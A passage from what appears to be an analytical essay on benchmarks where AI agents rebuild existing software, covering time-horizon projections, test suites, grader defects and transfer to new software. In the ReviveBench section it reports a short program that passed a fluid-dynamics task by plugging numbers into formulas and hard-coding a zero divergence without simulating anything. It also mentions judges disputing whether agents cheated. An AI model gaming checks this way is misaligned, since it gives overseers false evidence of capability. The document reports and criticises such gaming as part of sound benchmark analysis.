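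Here *t* is how long the task takes a skilled person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, e is about 2.718, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. If β is 0.6 and the time horizon is 40 hours, the model has an 86% chance of success on a 5-hour task and a 14% chance on a 320-hour task.

The chance depends only on the ratio of *h* to *t*. If the task becomes ten times longer, the model gets back to the same chance of success when its time horizon is also ten times longer. That takes log₂(10), or 3.3, doublings. In general:

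delay = doubling time × log₂(how many times longer the task is)

With a doubling every four months, a task ten times longer delays the same success rate by about 13 months, and one a thousand times longer by about 40 months. The 20-fold gap between METR's tasks and easily checked ones drops out of the calculation, as long as it stays constant. The result is more sensitive to the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Delay from tasks 10 times longer | Delay from tasks 1,000 times longer |
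|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 23 months | 70 months |
| 4 months | 13 months | 40 months |
| 3.5 months, Greenblatt's figure for 2025 | 12 months | 35 months |
| 4 months at first, each doubling taking 10% less time | 12 months | 26 months |

The last row is a simple version of what Greenblatt expects to happen once an agent can reliably notice and repair its mistakes. He thinks each doubling then becomes easier than the one before, because there is no obvious point at which the agent has to stop. In this example, even an endless series of doublings would take no more than 40 months in total, so models would be able to rebuild a program of any size within that time.

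MirrorCode scores rose from 30% to 56% in a year. If β is 0.6, that rise takes 1.8 doublings, so each one took six or seven months rather than four. A flatter curve, with β around 0.36, would fit a four-month doubling time. Nobody has published a measured value of β for reconstruction tasks, so either is possible.

These calculations also assume that writing ten times as many lines takes ten times as much work. A large program might take more, because its parts affect one another. If ten times the code took a person 15 times as long, the delay at four months per doubling would be nearly 16 months instead of 13.

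More often, though, the work is probably smaller than the number of lines suggests. One of MirrorCode's targets, `qsv_select`, comes from a project with 87,000 lines of code, but Clark describes its job as selecting and reordering the columns of a table. Most of those lines presumably do something else. Doxygen is a similar case in ProgramBench, because its tests reach so little of its code. Choosing programs by size alone could therefore cost a benchmark designer a lot of money without slowing the rise in scores.

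Pkl is an example of how quickly models can improve at rebuilding software. When Adamczewski recorded his podcast, the best models couldn't yet finish programs of Pkl's size. By the time of Clark's newsletter, Opus 4.7 had rebuilt Pkl.

A better way to find hard programs is to have a model try to rebuild them. Yang and colleagues found that mostly the same programs are difficult for different models. Models do well on small utilities such as fzf, which searches lists, and badly on FFmpeg and the typesetting program Typst. A benchmark designer could therefore test a cheap model on several hundred candidates and keep the ones it does worst on. Someone would have to check the tests for those programs carefully, since unfair tests also make a program look hard.

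There are also few enormous programs to choose from. The median ProgramBench program has 8,635 lines. Plenty of open-source programs are ten times that size, but a program a thousand times that size would have 8.6 million lines, more than three times as many as ProgramBench's largest program. Adamczewski gives two examples at that scale, the Linux kernel and the most complicated compilers, but the kernel doesn't suit a benchmark that compares printed output. Even with five suitable programs, a score of 50% would have a standard error of 22 points.

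At the rate Opus 4.7 worked on gotree, one attempt at a program a thousand times larger would take 19 months and cost $251,000. Faster models and teams of agents would shorten the run, but waiting for results could still take up much of the extra 40 months.

Choosing programs about ten times larger therefore seems sensible and might keep a benchmark useful for another year. Using programs much larger than that doesn't look practical.

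### What the gap between "almost" and "fully" resolved means

In May, GPT-5.5 almost resolved 27 of ProgramBench's 200 programs but fully resolved only one. That could mean the last few failures are very difficult to fix, or just that one failure among hundreds of tests rules out a perfect score.

MirrorCode suggests that much of the gap comes from the standard and the lack of feedback. Its best runs passed over 99% of the tests on 21 programs, and 17 of those programs had at least one perfect run. MirrorCode's agents could tell from the visible tests what was still wrong, while GPT-5.5 had to submit its ProgramBench programs without knowing that a few tests would fail.

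The comparison is a little unfair to ProgramBench, because a program there needs to pass only 95% of its tests to count as "almost resolved". A program with 770 tests can fail 38 of them. MirrorCode's figures also use the best of many attempts by several models.

Still, some of the remaining difficulty is real. On four of MirrorCode's programs, no run reached 99%, even with visible tests and a very large budget. Program-Agent, which corrects one mistake after another, raised the untrained Qwen model's share of tests passed from 34.9% to 55.7% and its almost resolved programs from 7 to 11, but the number it fully resolved stayed at one.

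Counting repairs, as Regehr did with Anthropic's compiler, would show which explanation fits a particular program. If a rebuilt jq fails 30 tests, the failures may all come from one mistake in how it prints decimal numbers, or from 30 different mistakes, some in features the agent never understood.

The gap between tests passed and programs fully resolved also makes it hard to predict when ProgramBench will saturate. If many programs are one or two fixes away from passing every test, a slightly more careful model could raise the fully resolved score from 7% to 40% without much change in the share of tests passed. People would probably call that a sudden leap in ability. The score could also stop well short of 100% because some of the tests are faulty.

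### What a saturated benchmark is still good for

Burnham thinks people worry too much about saturation, and that even a benchmark saturated on release day is informative. He said in Epoch AI's podcast that coding agents had recently improved very suddenly, so a run of saturated benchmarks was to be expected. Similar runs had happened at least twice before, and each time designers found harder tasks. Models mastered many of the easier language tests around the time of GPT-4, and the first reasoning models later mastered several mathematics benchmarks.

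Adamczewski cares less about when MirrorCode will saturate than about whether an AI system can do any software engineering task when given precise instructions. If models eventually rebuild every program in MirrorCode, that will be strong evidence that they can, for programs up to a certain size, and the finding will stay useful after scores stop rising.

A saturated benchmark is also still useful for comparing prices. If two models both rebuild gotree perfectly, but one costs $251 and the other $25, that matters to anyone choosing between them. Epoch AI would only need to publish cost and time next to each score. But these comparisons don't show what the best models can't yet do, which is usually what people want to learn from a new benchmark.

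Burnham suggests starting from a task you want an AI system to do today that it still can't do after half a day of trying. Designers of reconstruction benchmarks can apply this rule only to software that already exists.

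## Software that has no large test suite

Some of the most popular targets for reconstruction, such as C compilers and databases, come with tests that people have been adding to for decades. These accumulated tests make it much easier to tell whether a rebuilt program is correct, but new software starts without them.

### Where large test suites come from

SQLite, a database that runs inside other programs, has about 155,800 lines of code. Its tests have 92 million lines, 590 times as many, according to SQLite's page on testing. The developers don't consider a bug fixed until they have added a test that would have exposed it, and they have added thousands of tests this way.

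Most of the 92 million lines, though, probably come from a set of tests that runs 7.2 million queries on SQLite and four other databases, including PostgreSQL and Oracle, and checks that they all give the same answers. The data for these tests takes up 1.12 gigabytes, while the project's two main collections of test cases together take up about 0.1 gigabytes.

Older copies of the page, for SQLite 3.7.0 and SQLite 3.16.2, show how the tests grew:

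| Version | Lines of program code | Lines of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7.0 (2010) | 70,600 | 45.7 million |
| 3.16.2 (January 2017) | 122,900 | 91.6 million |
| 3.42.0 (May 2023) | 155,800 | 92.1 million |

The tests hardly grew after 2017, but the developers kept testing and now spend most of their computing time on *fuzzing*, feeding a program huge numbers of strange inputs. One of their fuzzers tries about 500 million a day. Most fuzzers can only detect crashes and similar obvious faults, because nobody has worked out the right answers for all those inputs.

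Anyone can copy SQLite's code, but one of its two main collections of test cases is private. SQLite's creator, Richard Hipp, hoped to sell those tests. According to Changelog's *How SQLite is tested*, nobody bought them, and he now regards them as the project's business value.

GCC's torture tests, nearly all of which Carlini's compiler passed, go back even further. According to the *C Language Testsuites* section of GCC's manual, they are fragments of C code that have "historically broken easily". GCC's developers run each one at several optimisation levels because some bugs appear only at certain levels. Many of the files have names that look like dates, and the earliest in GCC's folder of runnable tests is `900409-1.c`, presumably from 9 April 1990. Savoye, who wrote the script that runs the tests, credits the collection to Torbjörn Granlund. Others contributed too, and a March 1997 entry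 in GCC's record of changes credits six new tests to four people.

Developers of rival compilers use the same tests. When a team added support for RISC-V processors to LLVM, the torture tests were its main check that the new code worked, according to LLVM's *Adding GCC C Torture Suite to External Test Suites*. LLVM's test collection now includes a copy of the torture tests, with a list of tests to skip.

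Rival implementations of one standard also reveal disagreements about what it requires. A GCC file (the operating system project DragonFly BSD keeps a copy) lists tests from other suites that GCC's developers consider wrong. Some of those tests fail a compiler for giving a warning instead of an error about an invalid program, although the C standard requires only a "diagnostic" message, which can be a warning. Another test passes only if a function returns 1, but GCC's developers think the standard requires 0.

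Browser makers share web-platform-tests for much the same reason that database developers compare answers. Test262 serves a similar purpose for JavaScript engines. FFmpeg's suite, FATE, belongs to a single project and mostly checks that processing a sample file gives the same result as before.

A benchmark designer can't produce a history like this on demand, because many of the tests record mistakes that nobody had thought of until a user reported them.

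### The argument that the method can't reach new software

Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *TestSuiteBench*, point out that an agent rebuilding a program can check its work against existing tests or the original, while genuinely new software starts with only a description in words. Applied to benchmarks, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To score a program automatically, a benchmark needs a judge of correctness, which is anything that can tell right output from wrong without asking a person.
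2. The judge comes from a test history or a running program.
3. A lot of software work has neither.
4. So this kind of benchmark can't measure how well agents do that work.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but a judge doesn't always need the right answer. A program can check that a set of accounts balances without being given the correct totals.

The second claim is too strong. People can write a judge for software they have never run, using a published standard or mathematics. But they often get the judge wrong, so the obstacle is more practical than absolute.

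The third is true of new products but less true of business software, where many projects replace an old system that still works. Testers can then compare the new system's behavior with the old one's, at least where the two are supposed to behave the same way.

How far the conclusion holds therefore depends on what the designer has to start with.

### A running program but few tests

A program without an existing test suite can still be used as a rebuilding task if it runs, as ProgramBench's generated tests show. Yang and colleagues accept that any finite set of tests leaves some behaviour unchecked, but adding more is easy when the original program can be run to get the expected outputs.

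When software has no large test suite, someone still has to choose what to test. Egashira and colleagues measured how well an agent does this by planting faults in copies of existing programs and counting how many the agent's tests caught. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests caught 37.7% of the faults when it had only a written specification, and 38.1% when it could also run the original program. Access to the original made Sol's tests more accurate, raising the share that the original passed from 94.4% to 98.4%, but hardly improved its choice of what to test.

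Unlike Sol, the agent that wrote ProgramBench's tests could read the source code and measure which lines its tests had reached. A company that has lost the source code of an old payroll program would be in Sol's position. It could run records for 10,000 invented employees through the old and new programs and compare the payslips, but it would miss a mistake in the rule for changing pension schemes halfway through a month unless one of those employees made such a change. Real records from past years would be better, because they contain odd cases that nobody would think to invent.

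### Only a written specification

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this harder case with ReviveBench, a benchmark released in September. In ten of its tasks, the agent repairs scientific software that no longer runs. In the other 13, it builds the core, or *engine*, of an industrial program, such as a circuit simulator, a computer-aided design tool or an accounting system. For these, it gets three worked examples and a specification based partly on public standards, but no running copy of the program.

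Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 passed all 13 engine tasks. Sonnet 5 passed ten, GPT-5.6 Sol nine and Haiku 4.5 two. A program could pass without being perfect, as Opus 5's circuit simulator did with nine of the ten circuits right. The results also use each model's best run, and some models had more attempts than others. The paper lists only nine valid runs for Opus 5, which is hard to reconcile with its 13 passes.

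In the fluid-dynamics task, a program could get full marks without doing the simulation the task was meant to test. Fluid-dynamics programs normally divide space into a grid and calculate how a liquid or gas moves from one cell to the next. A few simple flows have exact formulas that make the grid unnecessary. The tests used those flows, and the task's specification included the formulas.

Liu and colleagues found a 134-line program that had no grid and just put numbers into the formulas. The program also had to report the flow's *divergence*, which should be zero if no fluid appears or disappears, and it always reported zero without calculating anything. It had failed only because one output field had the wrong name, and it passed every check once the researchers corrected the name.

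The three strongest models had written real solvers, with between 477 and 1,560 lines of code. But the task didn't require them to, so Liu and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that the results showed an ability to solve such equations. They could have prevented part of the problem by calculating the divergence from the program's output instead of asking for it. They did this in the chip-layout task, where the grader measures the length of the wires itself.

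### Mistakes in the graders

Liu and colleagues found 28 defects in the graders for their 23 tasks. In 24 cases the grader rejected correct work, and in two it accepted incorrect work. The researchers initially blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases. If they hadn't looked further, they would have published scores that were too low.

The method in the specification could not reach some of the required levels of accuracy. The researchers found four such levels by solving every case exactly as they had told the agents to and recording the error. They removed one case altogether.

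Another mistake was to count a task as passed if at least 90% of its cases were right. An agent could get full marks with 12 out of 13 circuit designs, even though the grader had proved that the thirteenth gave a wrong result for some input. A small error may be acceptable in a temperature forecast, but a circuit that is provably wrong needs fixing.

Some defects were hard to find because the researchers had written the reference program themselves. If its author misunderstands the specification, the expected answers will contain the same mistake, and running the reference program through the grader won't reveal it. In one task, the reference program responded to a signal one step later than an example in the specification showed. Liu and colleagues noticed only when three models produced identical logs with the response one step earlier. They now recommend working out some answers by hand.

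ReviveBench is good evidence that automatic scoring does not need an existing test suite or program. It also shows why designers like to have one. SQLite's developers can check its answers against four databases that millions of people use, while Liu and colleagues often had only a program they had just written to check against.

### Agents that build better than they test

Writing tests from a specification can be slow and error-prone for people, so an obvious solution is to have agents do it. *TestSuiteBench*, published in October, measures how well agents do this. Egashira and colleagues took 165 programs from ProgramBench, produced a detailed specification for each, and asked agents to write a complete test suite from it.

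They then ran each suite on an average of 74 faulty copies of the program, each breaking one requirement. One of the programs is ast-grep, which searches code for patterns. Its `run` command accepts several files, but in one faulty copy it ignored the second. Opus 5 caught the fault by testing the command with two files, but Sol tested it with only one and missed the fault.

The researchers also had the same agents write programs from the specifications, and scored those with ProgramBench's tests:

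| Model | Planted faults caught | Agent's tests that the original passes | ProgramBench tests that the agent's program passes | Cost of a test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
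| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. Their comparison exaggerates the gap between building and verifying, because the two scores measure different things. A program gets credit for every ordinary feature that works, but the planted faults are deliberately narrow. The median program has 679 reference tests, and only one of them catches a typical planted fault. The agents' programs are also imperfect, since one that passes 92% of 679 tests still fails 54.

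The weakness is also partly due to a lack of effort. Sol's suites were about a fifth as large as ProgramBench's. With more reasoning, Sol caught 46.5% of the faults instead of 31.3%, at about five times the cost.

These conditions were still favourable, because few people who ask for new software provide specifications this complete. An agent had written the specifications from ProgramBench's tests, so they covered everything those tests check, and the researchers had revised them to remove ambiguities. On 30 programs with extensive documentation from their developers, Sol caught 25.5% of the faults using the specifications and 4.0% using the documentation.

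Weak tests also limit how much an agent can improve its own work. In the earlier example of a program with 100 parts, an agent with a 95% chance of getting each part right was almost certain to finish within four passes, because it could find every mistake. If its tests can never find 45% of its mistakes, its chance of a perfect program is about 10%, however many passes it makes. An agent's real mistakes may be easier to find than the planted ones, so 10% is probably too low.

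### When the users disagree

Suppose a hospital wants software to schedule its operating theatres, which staff currently schedule with a whiteboard and phone calls. At 10:00 an emergency patient needs a theatre. The software can delay a hip replacement by four hours or cancel a hernia repair. The hip surgeon wants to start on time because the whole team is ready. The bed manager would delay the hip replacement because the hernia patient can go home the same day.

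A benchmark designer who writes a test for this situation has to pick one answer, and a program that gives the other will fail even if half the staff prefer it. The designer can't solve this by studying the problem more, because the hospital hasn't decided what it wants. Its staff may also change their minds after using the system for a month.

In ICAE-Bench, agents question a simulated user about a vague request. The simulated user can give consistent answers because a finished program already determines them, so the benchmark doesn't test how agents handle people who disagree. An agent building software for a hospital would get different answers from the surgeon and the manager, and would have to help them agree.

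Much of the system doesn't depend on the dispute, and a designer can write ordinary tests to check that it stores appointments, rejects 31 February and keeps patients' records private. The disputed rules may be a small part of the code, but they could easily determine whether the staff keep using the system or go back to the whiteboard.

### What can replace a test suite

Some rules hold for every acceptable schedule. No surgeon can be in two theatres at once, for example, and no nurse should work for 20 hours without a break. A program can check such rules without knowing the best schedule. ReviveBench checks rules of this kind in its business systems. In the accounting task, the grader checks after each new document that the accounts are still consistent, and a difference of one cent is a failure.

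These checks rule out many mistakes but don't show that the result is useful. Accounts can balance with a payment in the wrong place, and an empty theatre schedule passes a check that no surgeon is booked in two rooms at once. In *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) still prefer general rules to a single reference solution, because comparing against one solution can penalise equally good alternatives. They work at Tessl, which has built its own system for managing coding agents. They say the central open problem is how to specify what software should do without prescribing how it does it. In the hospital, that would mean defining a good schedule, which the staff can't agree on.

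A designer could ask several agents to build the same system independently and look for differences, much as SQLite's developers compare databases. Liu and colleagues found this useful for checking their own graders. Three models gave identical results for a foreign-currency calculation, but the reference result differed because it used a scaling factor missing from the specification.

Programs can also agree on a wrong answer. In another ReviveBench task, four programs calculated the same area, but the reference answer, which differed, was right. The shape's outline crossed itself. The researchers' software had repaired the outline before calculating the reference area but not when grading the agents' work, so the four programs had calculated the area of a different shape.

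Different AI models may also make the same mistakes. In TestSuiteBench, the tests by Opus 5, Sol and Gemini together missed 41% of the planted faults. If their misses had been independent, the three together would have missed only about 18%. Some faults are presumably hard for any tester to find, and the models may also share blind spots. In either case, agreement between three models is weaker evidence than agreement between three unrelated sources.

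For the hospital, differences between versions would be more useful than agreement. If two versions make opposite decisions about the hip replacement, the designer knows to ask the staff about it, whereas versions that all agree may just share an assumption about how hospitals work.

A formal proof can cover every possible input, which no test suite can do. In ReviveBench's task on designing digital circuits, the grader connects the agent's circuit to the original design so that any difference between the two would produce a signal. It then uses a solver to prove that no input can produce one.

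However, a proof guarantees correctness only if its assumptions are true. Axon, the compiler that Rinard tested, came with proofs that its main translation steps were correct. His random instruction sequences exposed defects only in parts that the proofs didn't cover: the code that writes out the final instructions and the mathematical model of the processor. The model, for example, put negative decimal numbers in the wrong order, so the proofs, though valid for the model, did not hold for the real processor.

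The hospital could get a proof that its system never double-books an operating theatre. Proving that the schedule is fair would first require a precise definition of fairness, and people would have to settle most of their disagreements about the schedule to write one.

**Grading with a language model.** When the output is a report or a design, a benchmark can give a language model a *rubric*, a list of specific points to check. In Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham described how APEX-Agents does this for tasks in law, consulting and investment banking. A task might ask whether a data breach violated a privacy law, and the agent would lose a point for failing to discuss a particular clause of a contract. He finds this kind of grading believable because the points are specific, but he is sceptical about asking a model to judge quality in general.

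A rubric of specific points works best when experts agree on what a good answer contains. For the hospital, a rubric could check whether the system explains each cancellation and notifies the ward in time. If the rubric also listed the correct choice of patient, it would have the same problem as an ordinary test. ProgramBench's judges often disagreed about whether agents had cheated, partly because the rules were open to interpretation.

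The Remote Labor Index, by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI systems on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork. Human graders see the client's brief, the AI system's work, and the human work that the client accepted. They judge whether the AI system's work would probably have satisfied the client. Burnham recalled that there were around a hundred tasks.

This worked well at the time of the podcast because the failures were obvious. In one example, the graders asked for a drawing of the Superman logo and got an unrecognisable blob. Burnham expects the work to become harder to judge as it improves. The method also requires one client to have accepted one piece of work, and the hospital doesn't have that acceptance yet.

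Human grading used to be far too expensive for most benchmarks, but Adamczewski thinks it could make sense for very large tasks. If an expert charges $100 an hour, a 40-hour week reviewing Carlini's C compiler would cost $4,000, a fifth of what the compiler cost to build. Burnham suggests using existing systems of human judgement. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, two judges score each solution using a detailed marking guide, discuss their assessments, and revise the guide when an unexpected approach comes up. Google submitted its AI system's solutions anonymously and had them graded the same way.

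In a hospital trial, surgeons, nurses and bed managers could each use the system for a month and grade it separately. Reporting one score for each group would be better than averaging the grades, which would hide any disagreement between groups. Even then, another hospital might give the same system very different scores.

### Whether success carries over to other software

Reconstruction benchmarks could still help predict how agents will do on software they can't test directly, and Burnham is fairly optimistic about this. He points out that coding agents have become useful for many jobs that don't look like benchmark tasks, although AI companies may have trained them on a much wider range of work than outsiders can see. He also thinks anyone with a precise specification or test suite can expect AI systems to build software like MirrorCode's programs, up to a certain level of complexity.

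ReviveBench provides some evidence that success doesn't depend on the software being famous. Three of its repair tasks use projects newer than the models' training data. Liu and colleagues deleted a central part of each project and asked the agent to write it again. Fable 5.1 passed eight of nine runs. On one older project, they also renamed the functions and files to make it harder for a model to recognise. The agents' code then looked much less like the original, but no model passed less often. These were small experiments, though, and the projects still came with code and documentation for the agent to study.

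TestSuiteBench suggests that a model's rank may carry over between tasks better than its score does. The six models rank in nearly the same order for building programs and for writing tests, with only neighbouring models changing places. But the best builder passes 92.7% of the reference tests, while the best test writer catches only 55.5% of the planted faults. Someone choosing a model for a new project could reasonably start with the best performers on a reconstruction benchmark, without expecting the same success rate.

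The evidence against transfer is mostly about existing software. Gorinova and colleagues cite a collection of 456,000 code changes that agents proposed to 61,000 projects. Developers accepted between 35% and 64% of them, depending on the agent or type of work. Gorinova and colleagues compare these rates with scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison is rough because developers also reject changes they don't need or have no time to review, and the agents weren't necessarily the ones with the high scores. Still, the gap is consistent with METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests.

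Adamczewski is more cautious than Burnham because he has seen other benchmarks disappoint people. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of office tasks, partly as an early indicator of automation. Models came close to the top score without a matching change in productivity statistics. Burnham attributes this to the tasks being self-contained, since each one comes with all the documents the agent needs. Reconstruction tasks are also self-contained. An agent rebuilding jq doesn't have to find out who will use it or persuade two people to agree on a feature.

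The drop may also be larger for software than for office documents. Greenblatt argues that agents do far better on work that is easy to check, and an agent building the hospital system would lack most of the feedback that helps an agent correct its copy of jq.

Designers could measure the drop by gradually giving models less to check their work against. The same models could build the same 20 programs first with a running copy and visible tests, then with only a detailed specification, and finally with a one-page request like those real clients write. Hidden tests could score the first two versions, and people could judge the third. If every model lost about the same amount at each step, a model's reconstruction score would be a useful guide to how it handles vaguer work. If some models lost far more than others, the score would be a poor guide even for choosing between models for that work.

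Adamczewski has also suggested having agents speed up important software that experts have already tried to make faster, such as the Rust compiler. The existing tests would show whether the compiler still worked, and timing it would show whether it was faster. This wouldn't help with the hospital's disagreement, but to succeed, an agent would have to improve on what people have already built.
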